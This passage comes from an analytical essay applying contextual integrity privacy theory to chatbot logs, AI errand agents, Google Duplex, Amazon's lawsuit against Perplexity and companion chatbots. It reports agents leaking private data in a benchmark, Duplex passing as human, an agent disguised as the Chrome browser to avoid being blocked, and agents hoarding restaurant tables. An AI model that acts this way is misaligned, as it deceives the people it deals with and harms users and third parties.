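| Use them to improve the service | No | Yes, after notice | Not if it is the carrier |

The company would violate the norms of all three comparison contexts if it passed identifiable logs to unrelated firms without the user's knowledge. An evaluator can be fairly confident in this presumption because it holds whichever comparison she prefers.

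The survey offers some support for this. Each respondent rated how appropriate it was to share ChatGPT conversations with somebody else in thirty described scenarios, and the average rating was about 38 out of 100. Ratings were lower if users hadn't been informed or if the conversations still contained identifying details. But even with consent in advance and those details removed, the researchers' model estimated a rating of only about 41 for sharing with a hospital to improve users' experience of AI.

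The comparisons lead to different conclusions about what the company itself may do with the logs. Even the comparison to a letter is ambiguous, because the company could be either the carrier or the addressee. Nissenbaum mentions that Benjamin Franklin insisted on privacy for the US mail, partly so that the service could play a meaningful social role. A carrier that follows this norm delivers letters without reading them. But an AI assistant has to process a message to answer it, which makes the company more like the addressee, who can normally keep a letter for years.

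The service call is the most permissive comparison, and also the easiest for a company to abuse. Callers often hear that the company may record them for training, but this has traditionally meant that supervisors use some calls to train staff. Training an AI model on millions of conversations is a different activity on a much larger scale. A call to an airline is also mostly about flights, whereas a user's log may contain her medical questions, finances and email drafts. Like Netty's records at Google, the log brings together information that she would once have divided among many people.

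Tran and colleagues' other results don't clearly support any of the three. Respondents rated chatbot conversations about as sensitive as their browsing history, more sensitive than email and less sensitive than texts and phone calls. The similarity to browsing history fits the library comparison best, but people can agree that information is sensitive without agreeing on who may keep it. The ratings also didn't detectably differ by recipient, even between a hospital and a big technology company. If users had already adopted the norms of libraries or of commerce, we would expect them to distinguish between recipients. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to sharing regardless of the recipient, or that the descriptions may have missed the distinctions people care about.

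The library's rule of deleting records promptly would reduce the harm from leaks. Tran and colleagues cite WotNot, a chatbot provider that exposed more than 340,000 private chat logs through an unprotected cloud system in 2024. But deletion could also prevent personalisation that users want. On average, respondents would let chatbots access their chat history in return for more personalised answers, but not their email, search history or devices.

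An evaluator could apply a different comparison to each conversation. Library norms would apply to a question about history, service-call norms to a complaint about a bill, and the norms for letters to a confession. This would follow Nissenbaum's advice to match by function, but the company would have to examine each conversation closely enough to classify it, which is itself a use of the log. The company also couldn't apply the strictest norm to everything, because a user who treats the assistant as a correspondent may want it to remember what she said. The comparisons therefore don't settle the rules on retention and training, and an evaluator would have to decide them by asking what the assistant is for.

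## Reasoning from purposes and values when norms are missing

Nissenbaum's 2011 essay also recommends that, for online cases with no straightforward precedent, the evaluator start from ends, purposes and values and work back from them to norms. Comparing a case with an older activity also depends on purposes, but it supplies a norm that some institution has already tried, whereas without a precedent the evaluator has to write the norm herself.

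Online tax filing is an easy case. The current US code on tax records dates from the 1970s and hardly covers online filing, so Nissenbaum asks what its confidentiality rules are for. The government relies on people to report their income honestly, and they do so more readily if they trust it to keep the information to itself. She uses these purposes to derive a presumption of strict confidentiality, under which officials may share a record only where a law explicitly allows it.

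### The politician's website

The politician's website that lets citizens "talk back" is a harder case because there is no older rule to extend. The site exists for frank political discussion, which Nissenbaum argues flourishes where people feel free. Visitors who expect the campaign to monitor them, or to pass on their views for money or favours, will be more guarded or less cooperative. Collecting all the data it can may help the campaign at the next election, but it undermines the discussion, so the norm should forbid it. Nissenbaum adds that her concern is the effect on the site's purpose, not on particular visitors, so her argument would hold even if no visitor were harmed.

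Researchers could test the argument's premise that monitoring makes people guarded. The premise about purpose is easier to dispute. A campaign manager might reply that the site exists to win an election by finding supporters, volunteers and donors. That purpose is respectable, since campaigning is also part of democracy, and it would justify collecting visitors' email addresses. Either purpose is a reason not to secretly sell visitors' opinions, because supporters who found out would leave. But whether the campaign can keep a list of who said what may depend on which purpose one accepts.

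An evaluator who accepts Nissenbaum's purpose still has several rules to choose from. The site could let people post anonymously, which might help timid visitors speak more frankly. It could instead require real names and delete its logs, since real names might discourage the abuse that drives other visitors away.

### The concession of 2019

By 2019 Nissenbaum had seen so many unprecedented practices that she conceded it may be impossible to find the relevant entrenched norms. One of her examples is mobile health, where wearable devices record a person's heart rate continuously and step counters can capture her gait and reveal early muscle and joint problems. Several new kinds of company receive this information, and a physician taking a patient's pulse once a year is not much of a precedent for that.

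Nissenbaum responded by allowing the evaluator to describe the flow by its five parameters and then go straight to the three layers of evaluation, without first comparing the flow with an old norm. She calls this work "messy, uncertain, and burdensome" but still thinks it is an ideal worth striving for.

Her discussion of targeted advertising gives an example. Data brokers sort people into categories such as "rural everlasting", which means older, less educated rural people with little money. Probably no old norm covers membership of a category that a broker has just invented, but Nissenbaum still evaluates the profiling. Advertising networks gain from it, while the people they profile arguably lose. Researchers have found that it discriminates unfairly by gender and race, and she thinks people in invented categories can be treated unfairly too. There is also growing evidence that targeting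 makes people trust online commerce less, which undermines the purposes of the marketplace. All three layers count against the practice, so she doesn't need to say how to weigh them.

An evaluator who skips the comparison also loses the presumption. Nobody then has to justify the practice unless she treats every novel flow as a violation, as Franchi and colleagues do. The result depends entirely on the evaluation stage, in which researchers have had little practice. Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024) report in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* that studies of human-computer interaction mostly use the theory to identify appropriate flows and rarely go on to evaluate them.

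### Whether rival theories do better

Nissenbaum admits that contextual integrity offers no quick way to assess a practice when norms are missing, but says it fares no worse than other accounts of privacy in which social norms play a role.

The last qualification matters because some accounts of privacy can judge a practice without an existing norm. If a company collects information and never tells anyone, this is a clear violation under a theory based on consent, as Diamantis points out, whether or not the practice has a precedent. A theory that equates privacy with secrecy can also give an immediate answer.

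Nissenbaum replies to these theories elsewhere in the same article, where she discusses raw data such as mouse clicks. Nobody defends secrecy or control as an absolute right over all information, so their defenders must explain why some flows deserve protection and others don't. To do this they have to appeal to harm, injustice or autonomy, which means they have only postponed the evaluation. Consent doesn't avoid the problem either, because a person who has no idea what her clicks reveal can't make a meaningful choice about sharing them.

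Other theories would struggle too. That is a good reason not to switch to one, but it doesn't help an evaluator decide what a step counter's maker may do with gait data. The comparison also gives up the most distinctive part of contextual integrity, its reliance on existing norms. Every serious theory weighs harms and general values, so without those norms, only contextual purposes set contextual integrity apart. Its value where norms are missing therefore depends on whether evaluators can identify these purposes and reason from them.

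### Rule's objection: people won't agree on the purposes

*Contextual Integrity and its Discontents* (Rule, 2019) argues that most social norms are contested, especially where practices are changing quickly, and that thinkers choose whichever interpretation fits the views they already hold. Rule thinks this flexibility helps explain why contextual integrity appeals to policymakers who want to defuse conflicts over privacy. According to Prégent, Rule makes the same complaint about purposes and values. He expects evaluations based on them to produce "friendly persuasion" more often than uniquely right answers.

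Prégent uses American health care to illustrate the problem. Much of the system is a market, so someone could argue that its dominant values are efficient diagnosis and getting new drugs to patients quickly, rather than the healing purposes Nissenbaum names. Prégent adds that the theory leaves unclear whether the evaluator should use the values a context has or the ones it ought to have.

Nissenbaum had already admitted that there is no consensus on what makes a good newspaper or school. People keep arguing about it, which she takes as a sign that they believe in some standard beyond profit. She is probably right, but people can believe in a standard without agreeing on what it is.

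An evaluator can better answer Rule's objection by testing a practice against each plausible reading of the purpose. A physician's secret sale of patient records fails on both the market reading and Nissenbaum's, because efficient diagnosis also depends on patients telling the truth, so evaluators don't need to agree about the purpose. But suppose the physician shares records with a drug company, without asking, to speed up the development of a treatment. An evaluator who prioritizes new drugs may approve, while one who prioritizes patients' trust may not. Rule's objection succeeds here because the choice of purpose decides the case. The evaluator should at least state which purpose she chose and what would follow from the alternative.

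### Prégent's objection: the technology changes the values

Prégent argues that some technologies change the values an evaluator would have used to judge them. She calls these socially disruptive technologies, and her examples include civil aviation, the contraceptive pill and the World Wide Web. An evaluator in 1960 who judged the pill by the accepted purposes of marriage would have relied on ideas that the pill was about to help change. After such a disruption, the old values have less authority and the new ones are still forming. Prégent concludes that contextual integrity can assess these technologies only in retrospect.

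She draws on *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (van de Poel and Kudina, 2022), which takes the idea of an indeterminate situation from the American philosopher John Dewey. People in an indeterminate situation feel that something is wrong but can't yet say what. In what Dewey calls a problematic situation, they already know what the problem is. To get from the first to the second, they have to inquire. They try to identify the problem, test a solution in practice, and try again if it fails. They bring values from earlier experience to this inquiry as hypotheses, which may need a new interpretation or turn out to be no help.

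Google Glass, glasses with a camera and an internet connection, put people in such a situation in 2013. Google promised wearers control over their own data, but this didn't help the people around them, who couldn't tell whether a wearer in a cinema or a gym locker room was filming. Some called Glass the end of privacy. According to van de Poel and Kudina, people then worked out other conceptions of privacy that suited the situation better. One concerned civil inattention, the courtesy by which strangers in public politely ignore each other.

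Inquiries like this can change values to different degrees. People may reinterpret a value for one case only, which van de Poel and Kudina call value dynamism. If the new interpretation carries over to other cases, they call it value adaptation. Their example of adaptation is the European right to be forgotten, which followed years of complaints from people whose old photographs or convictions kept turning up online. Occasionally a new value emerges, as they think sustainability did in the twentieth century. The boundaries between these categories are uncertain, and they accept that the right to be forgotten might not be adaptation, since a 1974 British law already allowed some offenders to leave their convictions behind.

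This account supports Prégent less than she suggests. She uses it to show that a disruption unsettles people's values, but the people in it start inquiring during the disruption, using the values they already have. Van de Poel and Kudina say that pre-existing values are always there in some sense, and that cases in which none of them helps may be rare. Like the people around the wearers, an evaluator in 2013 could have asked what privacy protects in a locker room and noticed that giving the wearer control over his data doesn't protect it.

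Prégent also admits that she has no threshold for how disruptive a technology must be before the theory no longer applies to it. An evaluator who followed her advice often wouldn't know whether to proceed. If the evaluator waited, people would be using the technology without any assessment. O'Neill's more general version of the theory, in *Contextual Integrity as a General Conceptual Tool for Evaluating Technological Change*, is better suited to change because it includes a mechanism for re-evaluating existing values as well as norms.

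Prégent is still right that an early evaluation lacks the authority of one based on settled values. The evaluator can't know which of her values people will keep, so she should treat her verdict as provisional and plan to revisit it. She may also start from a poor hypothesis, as Google did when it assumed that the privacy at stake was the wearer's.

### Diamantis's objection: the better-funded side will win

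Diamantis asks what would happen if courts adopted contextual integrity as a legal rule. He imagines a neutral judge who sincerely wants to apply it but has to weigh the purposes of the context along with an open-ended list of general values, including freedom, efficiency, wealth and democracy. The theory doesn't rank them. Vague and complicated standards tend to favour whichever side can afford better lawyers and experts, and he expects that side to be the company in privacy cases.

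Companies have other advantages. They want similar things from the law, so they can make the same case in many courts, while the individuals who sue them are unorganised and want different things. They design the platforms, so they influence what people come to expect there. They also write the privacy policies, which may be the only written evidence of those expectations that a judge can find.

Reasoning from purposes seems especially vulnerable to this. A company that disputes an old norm has to deal with evidence of what people have long done and expected, but when it disputes the purpose of a new platform, much of the evidence is its own description of the product.

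Nissenbaum foresaw such a contest. *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (2018) discusses a principle under which companies would use personal data in ways consistent with the context in which consumers provided it. She expected interested parties to compete to make their own interpretation of "context" authoritative, and she offered contextual integrity as the best interpretation. But this doesn't answer Diamantis's objection, because he expects the parties to keep competing within her interpretation.

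Diamantis's prediction is plausible, but he says that contextual integrity may still be the best theory available, and that the theories already established in American law are visibly reducing privacy. His argument concerns disputes that reach a judge before the purpose has been settled. A legislature can settle the purpose beforehand, or require the company to show that its practice serves that purpose.

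Diamantis himself suggests repairing the theory by giving priority to one party's view of the context, ranking the values, or prohibiting certain practices in every context. He wonders whether the result would still be contextual integrity. Prohibiting only practices that defeat every plausible purpose of their context would avoid this worry. The lawyers could still dispute the facts, but they would gain little by arguing for one purpose over another.

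### Whether a new context has purposes, and who may state them

All three objections assume that there is a purpose to argue about, but a new context may not have one yet. In *Purposes in law and in life*, Almeida, Knobe and colleagues ran four studies of how people attribute purposes to objects and rules. Current practice mattered more than original intention or moral value. If people think about contexts in the same way, which the studies didn't test, a new context will have little purpose until people have used it for a while. Benthall and Haynes give a similar account of contextual integrity, in which spheres of social life organise themselves around purposes that then carry more weight than any one person's choice, a process that presumably takes time.

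The difficulty doesn't arise for the politician's website because only its norms are missing. People had discussed politics for centuries before any politician had a website, and they could already say what the discussion was for. Nissenbaum's method works best in cases like this, where a new practice enters an old context. If the context itself is new, the evaluator has only general values and various people's hopes for the context to work from.

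The founders are usually the first to state those hopes. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, wrote in an early paper that advertising creates mixed incentives for a search engine, and that there should be a competitive one that was transparent and belonged to the academic world. Google later depended on advertising, but Nissenbaum would still hold it to standards of good search. The founders' statement is good evidence of what those standards might be, but it can't be the final authority, because a founder who could set the purpose alone could also change it when the business changed.

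Users have a better claim to decide a product's purpose if purposes depend on practice. People who confide in ChatGPT about their mental health have given it a purpose, whatever its maker intended. But users may overlook everyone else. Bystanders, rather than the users of Google Glass, found Google's idea of privacy inadequate. People affected by a product should therefore have a say even if they never use it. Lawmakers can speak for all of these groups, and with more authority than any of them, but they often act late.

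Prinzing, Rose and colleagues (2024), in *From artifacts to human lives*, found that original design, present practice, morality and effectiveness influence what people think a thing is for. How much design and practice mattered depended on who had designed the thing and who was using it, which suggests that people treat some parties as authorities over its purpose. This doesn't establish who is entitled to decide the purpose, so an evaluator would do better to treat each group's statement of it as evidence. She can rely on a purpose that the founders announced, that users act on and that those affected accept. If the groups disagree, she must test the practice against each purpose they propose.

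### An agent for a block of flats

Testing every candidate works well for ruling out practices that would defeat any plausible purpose, but is much less useful for choosing between rules that would all work. Suppose a landlord installs an AI agent in a block of thirty flats. Residents can use it to report repairs, complain about noise and message neighbours. In the first week, nobody has settled expectations about what it may repeat to whom. The landlord says the agent is there to keep the building in good condition. The residents want their repairs done, as well as quiet and tolerable relations with their neighbours.

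The company that supplies the agent proposes that it also count each resident's reports and complaints, so that the landlord can use the totals to decide whose lease to renew. Residents who learned of this would stop reporting leaks. The landlord would have damp walls, and the residents would get neither repairs nor quiet. A landlord might privately want to get rid of demanding tenants, but he couldn't announce this as the agent's purpose and still expect them to use it. Because the feature would work against the purposes of both the landlord and the residents, the evaluator can reject it without deciding whose purpose comes first.

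Complaints about noise are harder. The agent could pass on a complaint with the complainant's name, pass it on without the name, or wait until two flats have complained. Naming the complainant lets the neighbours talk it over and discourages malicious complaints. Leaving out the name protects a resident who is afraid of the neighbour making the noise. Waiting for a second complaint filters out private grudges, but doesn't help if only one flat can hear the noise. All three rules help to some extent to keep the building quiet and the neighbours on good terms.

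More facts would help. If the evaluator learned that several residents feared retaliation, she could reject the first rule, but two would remain, and neither serves the building's purposes better. The residents could vote, or try one rule for six months and then reconsider. Residents of the block next door might reasonably choose the other.

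## Errands that AI agents run for people

People have long sent assistants, relatives and hired agents to shop and make bookings for them, so many norms already exist for an AI agent that runs errands. It starts with more guidance than the agent in the block of flats, where residents had to settle nearly everything themselves. But it also deals with shops, websites and strangers, and fewer norms cover how it should treat them.

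### What personal agents do now

OpenAI and Meta both launched personal agents in September 2026. OpenAI calls its agents Dots, and at first offered them only to Pro subscribers. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the launch was limited because Dots use a lot of computing power and because starting small would help the company and its users learn what people do with them. On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan worldwide.

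OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes mostly domestic errands. A Dot can notice that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once she approves. It can also help rearrange volunteers' shifts at an event she is organising. Dots can sign in to websites with stored passwords, and US subscribers can approve purchases that a Dot proposes. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Dots will soon have their own email addresses, so a user will be able to copy her Dot into a conversation with other people.

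Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes Muse, an agent that can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate for its user. It is free for most uses. Muse works through its own browser on a virtual computer, where a second agent, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Muse also checks with the user, who can read a full record of what it has done and plans to do, before it sends an email or buys something.

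### Norms that carry over from human assistants

The law of agency governs people who act on behalf of someone else, called the principal. It requires an agent to be loyal, acting for the principal's benefit and not the agent's own. An agent must also stay within the authority the principal has given and keep the principal's affairs confidential. People expect much the same of a personal assistant, even if neither side has thought about the law. An assistant who books her employer's flights with whichever airline pays her a commission is disloyal. If she upgrades him to first class without asking, she exceeds her authority.

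An evaluator can compare an AI agent's behavior with these norms. For example, Muse's rule of asking before it spends money follows the norm about authority. Loyalty is harder to check, because the company that supplies the agent has interests of its own. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report that participants in their symposium's opening panel worried about the word "agent", because it suggests somebody working for the user and can hide the supplier's commercial incentives. Meta says that Muse doesn't share users' conversations with its advertising systems, which is a promise about confidentiality. Loyalty would also require Muse not to steer its user towards shops that pay Meta, but the announcement doesn't mention this.

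It is also unclear who would answer for a breach. Agency law places its duties on people and companies, so a user whose AI agent is disloyal has to seek a remedy from the supplier, probably under her contract or consumer law. The responsible company may be hard to identify because, as Jenkins and colleagues point out, a single agent may combine a model, plug-ins and other services that different parties maintain. The old norms can still show that an agent acted badly, even if nobody can yet say who should pay.

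### Norms that are missing

The norms for human assistants mostly protect the principal. They give less protection to third parties, meaning anyone else the agent's actions affect. A human agent must not defraud the people she deals with, and she is also expected to be courteous. She has never needed a rule about telling people that she is human, and shops have seldom needed one about whether a customer can send somebody else.

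An AI agent raises both questions on its first errand, along with smaller ones about the user's friends. Meta's announcement describes Muse remembering guests' dietary restrictions before it sends out invitations to a dinner party. This probably conforms to an old norm, since guests tell a host what they can't eat so that she can plan the menu, and she might well tell a caterer. But if a user copies her Dot into an email thread, it receives whatever her friends write there. They may not know that it can remember their messages, and there is no settled norm on whether it may use them for a later errand.

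### Booking a table, step by step

Suppose a user asks her agent to book dinner for four on Friday at eight. The first restaurant's online form has a box for a home address. The agent enters her address, finds that no table is free, and tries four other restaurants.

The evaluator first identifies the context, which is dining out. It has familiar roles and purposes, and using an AI agent to make the booking doesn't change them. She then describes the flow of the address by its five parameters. The user is the subject and the agent is the sender, acting for her. The recipient is the restaurant, along with any company that runs its booking system. The information is a home address, and the transmission principle is that the agent provides it in order to get a table. Next, the evaluator looks for norms and compares them with each thing the agent did:

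| What the agent does | Closest existing norm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the first restaurant for a table | Diners can ask, or send somebody to ask | Conformance |
| Gives the restaurant the user's home address | Diners usually give a name and a phone number, and assistants don't disclose more than the errand needs | Breach |
| Leaves the address there after the booking fails | None that clearly applies | Gap |
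| Tries four other restaurants | Diners can ask around | Conformance |

The evaluation stage confirms that giving the address was wrong. The restaurant now knows where the user lives and which evening she plans to be out, while she had no say in the disclosure and got nothing in return. It didn't serve the purpose of the context either, because an address doesn't help a restaurant seat or feed anybody. The agent should have left the box empty or, if the form required an address, asked her first. If it also gave the address to the other four restaurants, it repeated the breach each time.

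The right way to handle the address after the booking fails is less obvious. When a diner phones a full restaurant, the person who answers usually writes nothing down, so nobody has needed a norm for this. European data protection law can give the user a right to have the address erased, but it doesn't settle whether her agent should request this without being told to. The evaluator can reason from the purpose for which the address was shared, as Nissenbaum did with the politician's website. The restaurant received the address to arrange a meal it can't provide, so it has no further reason to keep the address. The agent should at least tell the user where her address went and offer to request its deletion.

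Requiring the user's approval wouldn't have prevented this. Jenkins and colleagues note that a person supervising an agent may see only the final result and miss the events that mattered several steps earlier. Here the user approves a table at the third restaurant and never learns about the form at the first. A full record like Muse's would help only if she read it.

### From one booking to a thousand

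Suppose an agent reserves a table at five restaurants, lets the user choose one, and cancels the other four. Some diners already do this on a smaller scale, and the norm they recognise is to cancel tables they won't use. An agent that cancels promptly follows this norm better than many people do.

If 200 users in a town each have such an agent, the agents hold 1,000 tables for 200 meals. Until the users choose, nobody else can book the 800 tables they won't use. If the town has only 1,000 tables, the next person to look will find every restaurant full. Restaurants may not fill the cancelled tables in time, and some will have turned away customers who wanted them.

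Holding spare restaurant tables was harmless when people had to call for each one, because the tedium kept the numbers down. If one diner in ten held a spare table, 200 diners would make 220 bookings, and restaurants could cope, so nobody needed a norm limiting how many tables a person could hold. An agent can make five bookings as easily as one. An agent loyal to its user also has a reason to hold several tables when they are scarce, because that gives the user a better chance of dinner. Other agents then have a reason to hold even more.

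Restaurants could respond by overbooking, but this works badly. If a restaurant has 20 tables and each booking has a one in five chance of being the one its user keeps, it would have to accept 100 bookings to fill the room on an average night. If users choose independently, more than 20 parties would turn up on about 44% of nights, and the restaurant would have to send some away.

An evaluator who applies contextual integrity to one agent at a time can miss the harm done when many AI agents hold restaurant tables. Each agent conforms to the norm about cancelling, so she stops before weighing the effects. She can avoid this mistake by also describing the practice at the scale it is likely to reach. No existing norm covers 200 agents holding most of a town's tables, so she treats this as a gap and evaluates it. Restaurants lose money, and diners without agents can't get a table, which is unfair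 because they did nothing differently. Reservations exist so that restaurants can plan and diners can rely on having a table, and mass holding undermines both purposes.

The agents therefore owe third parties something that the norms for human assistants don't specify. Several rules would work, such as allowing one hold per party, letting holds lapse after ten minutes, or requiring a deposit for each table. A town could try one of these as an interim rule. If a single company supplies most of the agents, it could also limit the holds itself, which no individual diner could have done.

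### How often agents break norms that exist

Holding tables is a problem because no norm forbids it, but agents also break existing norms. *Capable but Careless* introduces AgentCIBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents break norms about sharing information. Each scenario gives the agent an ordinary request, a recipient and a simulated workspace of six applications filled with data, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop. In one example, the user wants to send a colleague a list of office supplies, but the user's open shopping list also contains personal items. Each scenario specifies what the agent's message must include and leave out. The agent leaks if its message contains even one item it should have left out.

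The researchers wrote 28 everyday requests as starting points. A search program then altered them repeatedly and kept versions in which other models completed the task but also leaked private information. This produced 117 scenarios. Seventy-five contain a vague request, such as an instruction to summarise a list. Another 24 test whether the agent adjusts to the recipient, and 18 test whether it picks up private items displayed beside the ones it needs.

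The researchers tested fifteen agents, which completed 68.8% of the tasks on average and leaked in 67.9% of the scenarios. Twelve of the fifteen leaked in more than half. Agents that completed more tasks did not reliably leak less. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 96.6% of the tasks and leaked in 98.3% of the scenarios, while Claude Opus 4.7 completed 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. Because the search program selected scenarios that cause leaks, the researchers use the rates to rank agents, not to estimate how often agents leak in ordinary use. They also tried three simple remedies, which cut leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points in runs where the agent attempted the task, and the agents completed more tasks as well. This suggests that developers can correct much of the problem when they know the norm.

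A test like this can't score an agent's conduct where no norm has formed, because someone has to decide beforehand what the agent must leave out. That is easy for the office supplies, since almost anyone would agree that a colleague shouldn't receive the personal items. There is no comparable agreement about whether an agent should ask a fully booked restaurant to delete an address. If the researchers picked an answer, the score would measure whether the agent agreed with them. Other substitutes for norms have the same weakness.

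AgentCIBench also scores each agent's message separately. An agent that holds five tables might give each restaurant only a name and a phone number, which leaks nothing. All 200 agents could get perfect scores even if their reservations left no tables for anyone else in town.

### Google Duplex and the duty to disclose

At its developer conference in May 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that phoned businesses to make bookings. Google played recordings of calls to a hair salon and a restaurant. Duplex spoke in a natural voice, with pauses and the occasional "um", and the people who answered gave no sign of knowing the caller was a machine. Critics accused Google of deceiving them. Within days the company promised that Duplex would identify itself, and Duplex did so in demonstrations that summer.

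Duplex may have had no disclosure norm to violate. A caller who sounded human had always been human, so receptionists had no reason to expect an announcement, and on Bicchieri's definition such a norm couldn't have existed yet. But critics could also appeal to an old norm against impersonation, which Duplex seemed to violate by saying "um", since that helped it pass for a person. Impersonation is the more convincing description of the recordings that Google played. It wouldn't apply to a system with an obviously robotic voice, or to one that sent a plain email without mentioning that it was a machine.

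In any case, disclosing that the caller is a machine serves the purposes of the call. A receptionist who knows this can speak more clearly, ask for a human if the machine gets confused, and take into account that it may be recording her. The main drawback for the user is the risk that some businesses will hang up.

Lawmakers have since filled part of the gap. In 2018 California banned using bots to mislead people online in order to sell them something or influence their vote, but the ban doesn't clearly cover a phone call to book a table. The European Union's broader AI Act requires companies to design AI systems so that people who interact directly with them know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This rule seems to cover a Dot that writes to a stranger from its own email address. But it applies only to interactions with people, and on many errands the agent deals only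 with a website.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, disagree about whether an agent needs a website's permission and must identify itself. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products weren't authorised to use the store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string (text that identifies software to a website) that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. In October 2025, Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as the Chrome browser. According to Search Engine Journal, Perplexity answered that the assistant works for people who have given it access to their accounts, and therefore inherits their permissions.

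Amazon proposed a norm that agents identify themselves and leave if the website refuses them, while Perplexity proposed that an agent be able to go wherever its user can. Disclosure matters much more here than it did for Duplex, because an agent that identifies itself to Amazon may be unable to run the errand.

Both sides also borrowed norms from older activities. In *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, Rijo (2026) reports that Perplexity compared its assistant to the Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details. Amazon replied that Perplexity had described the assistant as acting like an efficient human shopper. The human comparison can also help Perplexity, because shops don't usually turn away a customer's human assistant.

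Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian laws against computer hacking, and in March 2026 a district court temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, soon put that order on hold and threw it out on 4 August. The court reasoned that the hacking laws apply to whoever "accesses" a computer, that only a person can do this, and that the assistant is a tool. The assistant runs in a browser on the shopper's own machine. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions from them, but those servers don't access Amazon's. The court therefore concluded that the shopper is the one accessing Amazon. The judges didn't decide which side had the better comparison.

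The appeals court did consider the wider effects of a ban. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court as saying that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". This resembles the evaluation stage of contextual integrity, since consumer choice is one of the purposes of a marketplace. But the ruling did not decide between the two norms, because Amazon can still set rules for agents in its terms of service.

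On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left its decision in place, and the case has continued in the district court. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted, and relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta refused to remove the store from the agent. Muse may have less protection than Comet under the August ruling, because its browser runs on Meta's virtual machine and not on the shopper's computer.

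Amazon's statement about Muse offers a better comparison than Safari: food delivery apps. A spokesperson said that apps that buy from other businesses for customers should operate openly and respect those businesses' decisions about taking part, as delivery apps do with restaurants. Like a delivery app, Meta is a large company acting for many customers at once, so a shop has more reason to want to know about it than about one customer's assistant. But a delivery app also shows the restaurant's menu to the public and organises deliveries, whereas a shopping agent may only place an order that its user could have placed herself.

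Amazon's more specific complaints support different rules. It says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says these details go into secure storage and that Muse can't see them. Security concerns are a good reason to make agents identify themselves, and the restaurants also need identification to limit how many tables agents hold. Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages. This is a weaker reason to exclude agents, because a shopper may have sent one to avoid browsing those pages.

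An evaluator could therefore accept the part of Amazon's norm that requires agents to identify themselves, but limit the part that lets shops turn them away. A large shop would need a reason connected to security or to the agent's conduct to refuse an agent. Without some such limit, companies will still have a reason to disguise their agents. Amazon's contract claim counts against a limit. The message that Muse's users see says that unauthorised agents violate Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed", but Amazon wrote those conditions, and its customers had to accept them to shop there.

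## Companion relationships with AI

Companies design companion AI systems to offer friendship, romance or emotional support over months or years, rather than to complete a task such as booking a restaurant table. Replika gives each user a single companion whose appearance and personality they can customise, and subscribers can choose whether it acts as a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. Character.AI offers many characters, including ones that users have written.

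People also use general-purpose assistants for companionship. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 UK adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of them had used assistants such as ChatGPT, and few had used a product made for companionship.

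Estimates of use vary with the population surveyed and the question asked. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five companion apps, cites a global survey in which 70.5% of respondents used AI for emotional support. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of US teenagers in which about three-quarters had used an AI companion and more than half used one at least a few times a month. Both surveys date from 2025, so use may well be higher now.

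### Too many norms

The context of companion chatbots is difficult to identify because users treat the same chatbot as several things. Zhang and colleagues asked Character.AI users to describe their relationships with chatbots, and asked again about a year later. Of the 331 who were still using them, 180 described more than one type of use. The two most common descriptions were a supportive companion (about 42%) and a tool, assistant or system (about 41%).

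A companion resembles a friend, a romantic partner, a therapist, a diary and a paid product. Each supplies norms, which are roughly as follows:

| Source of norms | Keeping confidences | Honesty about what it is | Encouraging other relationships | Ending the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | Keeps secrets unless somebody is in danger | Doesn't pretend to be someone else | Is glad of your other friends | Either can leave, often by drifting away |
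| Partner | Keeps secrets | Also admits to a change of heart | Welcomes friends, but usually not rivals | Either can leave, but owes an explanation |
| Therapist | Keeps them by law, with exceptions for danger | States her qualifications | Helps the patient build them | Plans the ending with the patient |
| Diary | Nobody else reads it | No norm | No norm | The owner stops writing and keeps the book |
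| Paid product | The company follows its privacy policy | The company doesn't advertise falsely | No norm | The customer cancels, or the company withdraws the product |

All five sets of norms let the user leave whenever she likes. They differ most on the user's other relationships. A therapist succeeds when her patient no longer needs her, but a company loses a subscriber when that happens. They also differ on what may be shared, since a privacy policy can permit sharing that would end a friendship. If a product advertises therapy, the therapist's norms apply by Mussgnug's argument, but most companions advertise friendship or romance.

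### Which human norms carry over

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, offer a more systematic way to compare these roles. They describe human relationships by four functions:

- **Care** means meeting another person's needs without expecting anything specific in return.
- **Transaction** means exchanging benefits while keeping track of who owes what.
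- **Hierarchy** means coordinating people who have unequal authority.
- **Mating** covers sexual and romantic bonds.

People expect some of these functions in a given relationship and object to others. Close friends should care for each other and usually avoid tracking who owes what. Romantic partners combine care with mating, while the relationship between a boss and an employee involves hierarchy and transaction but should not involve mating.

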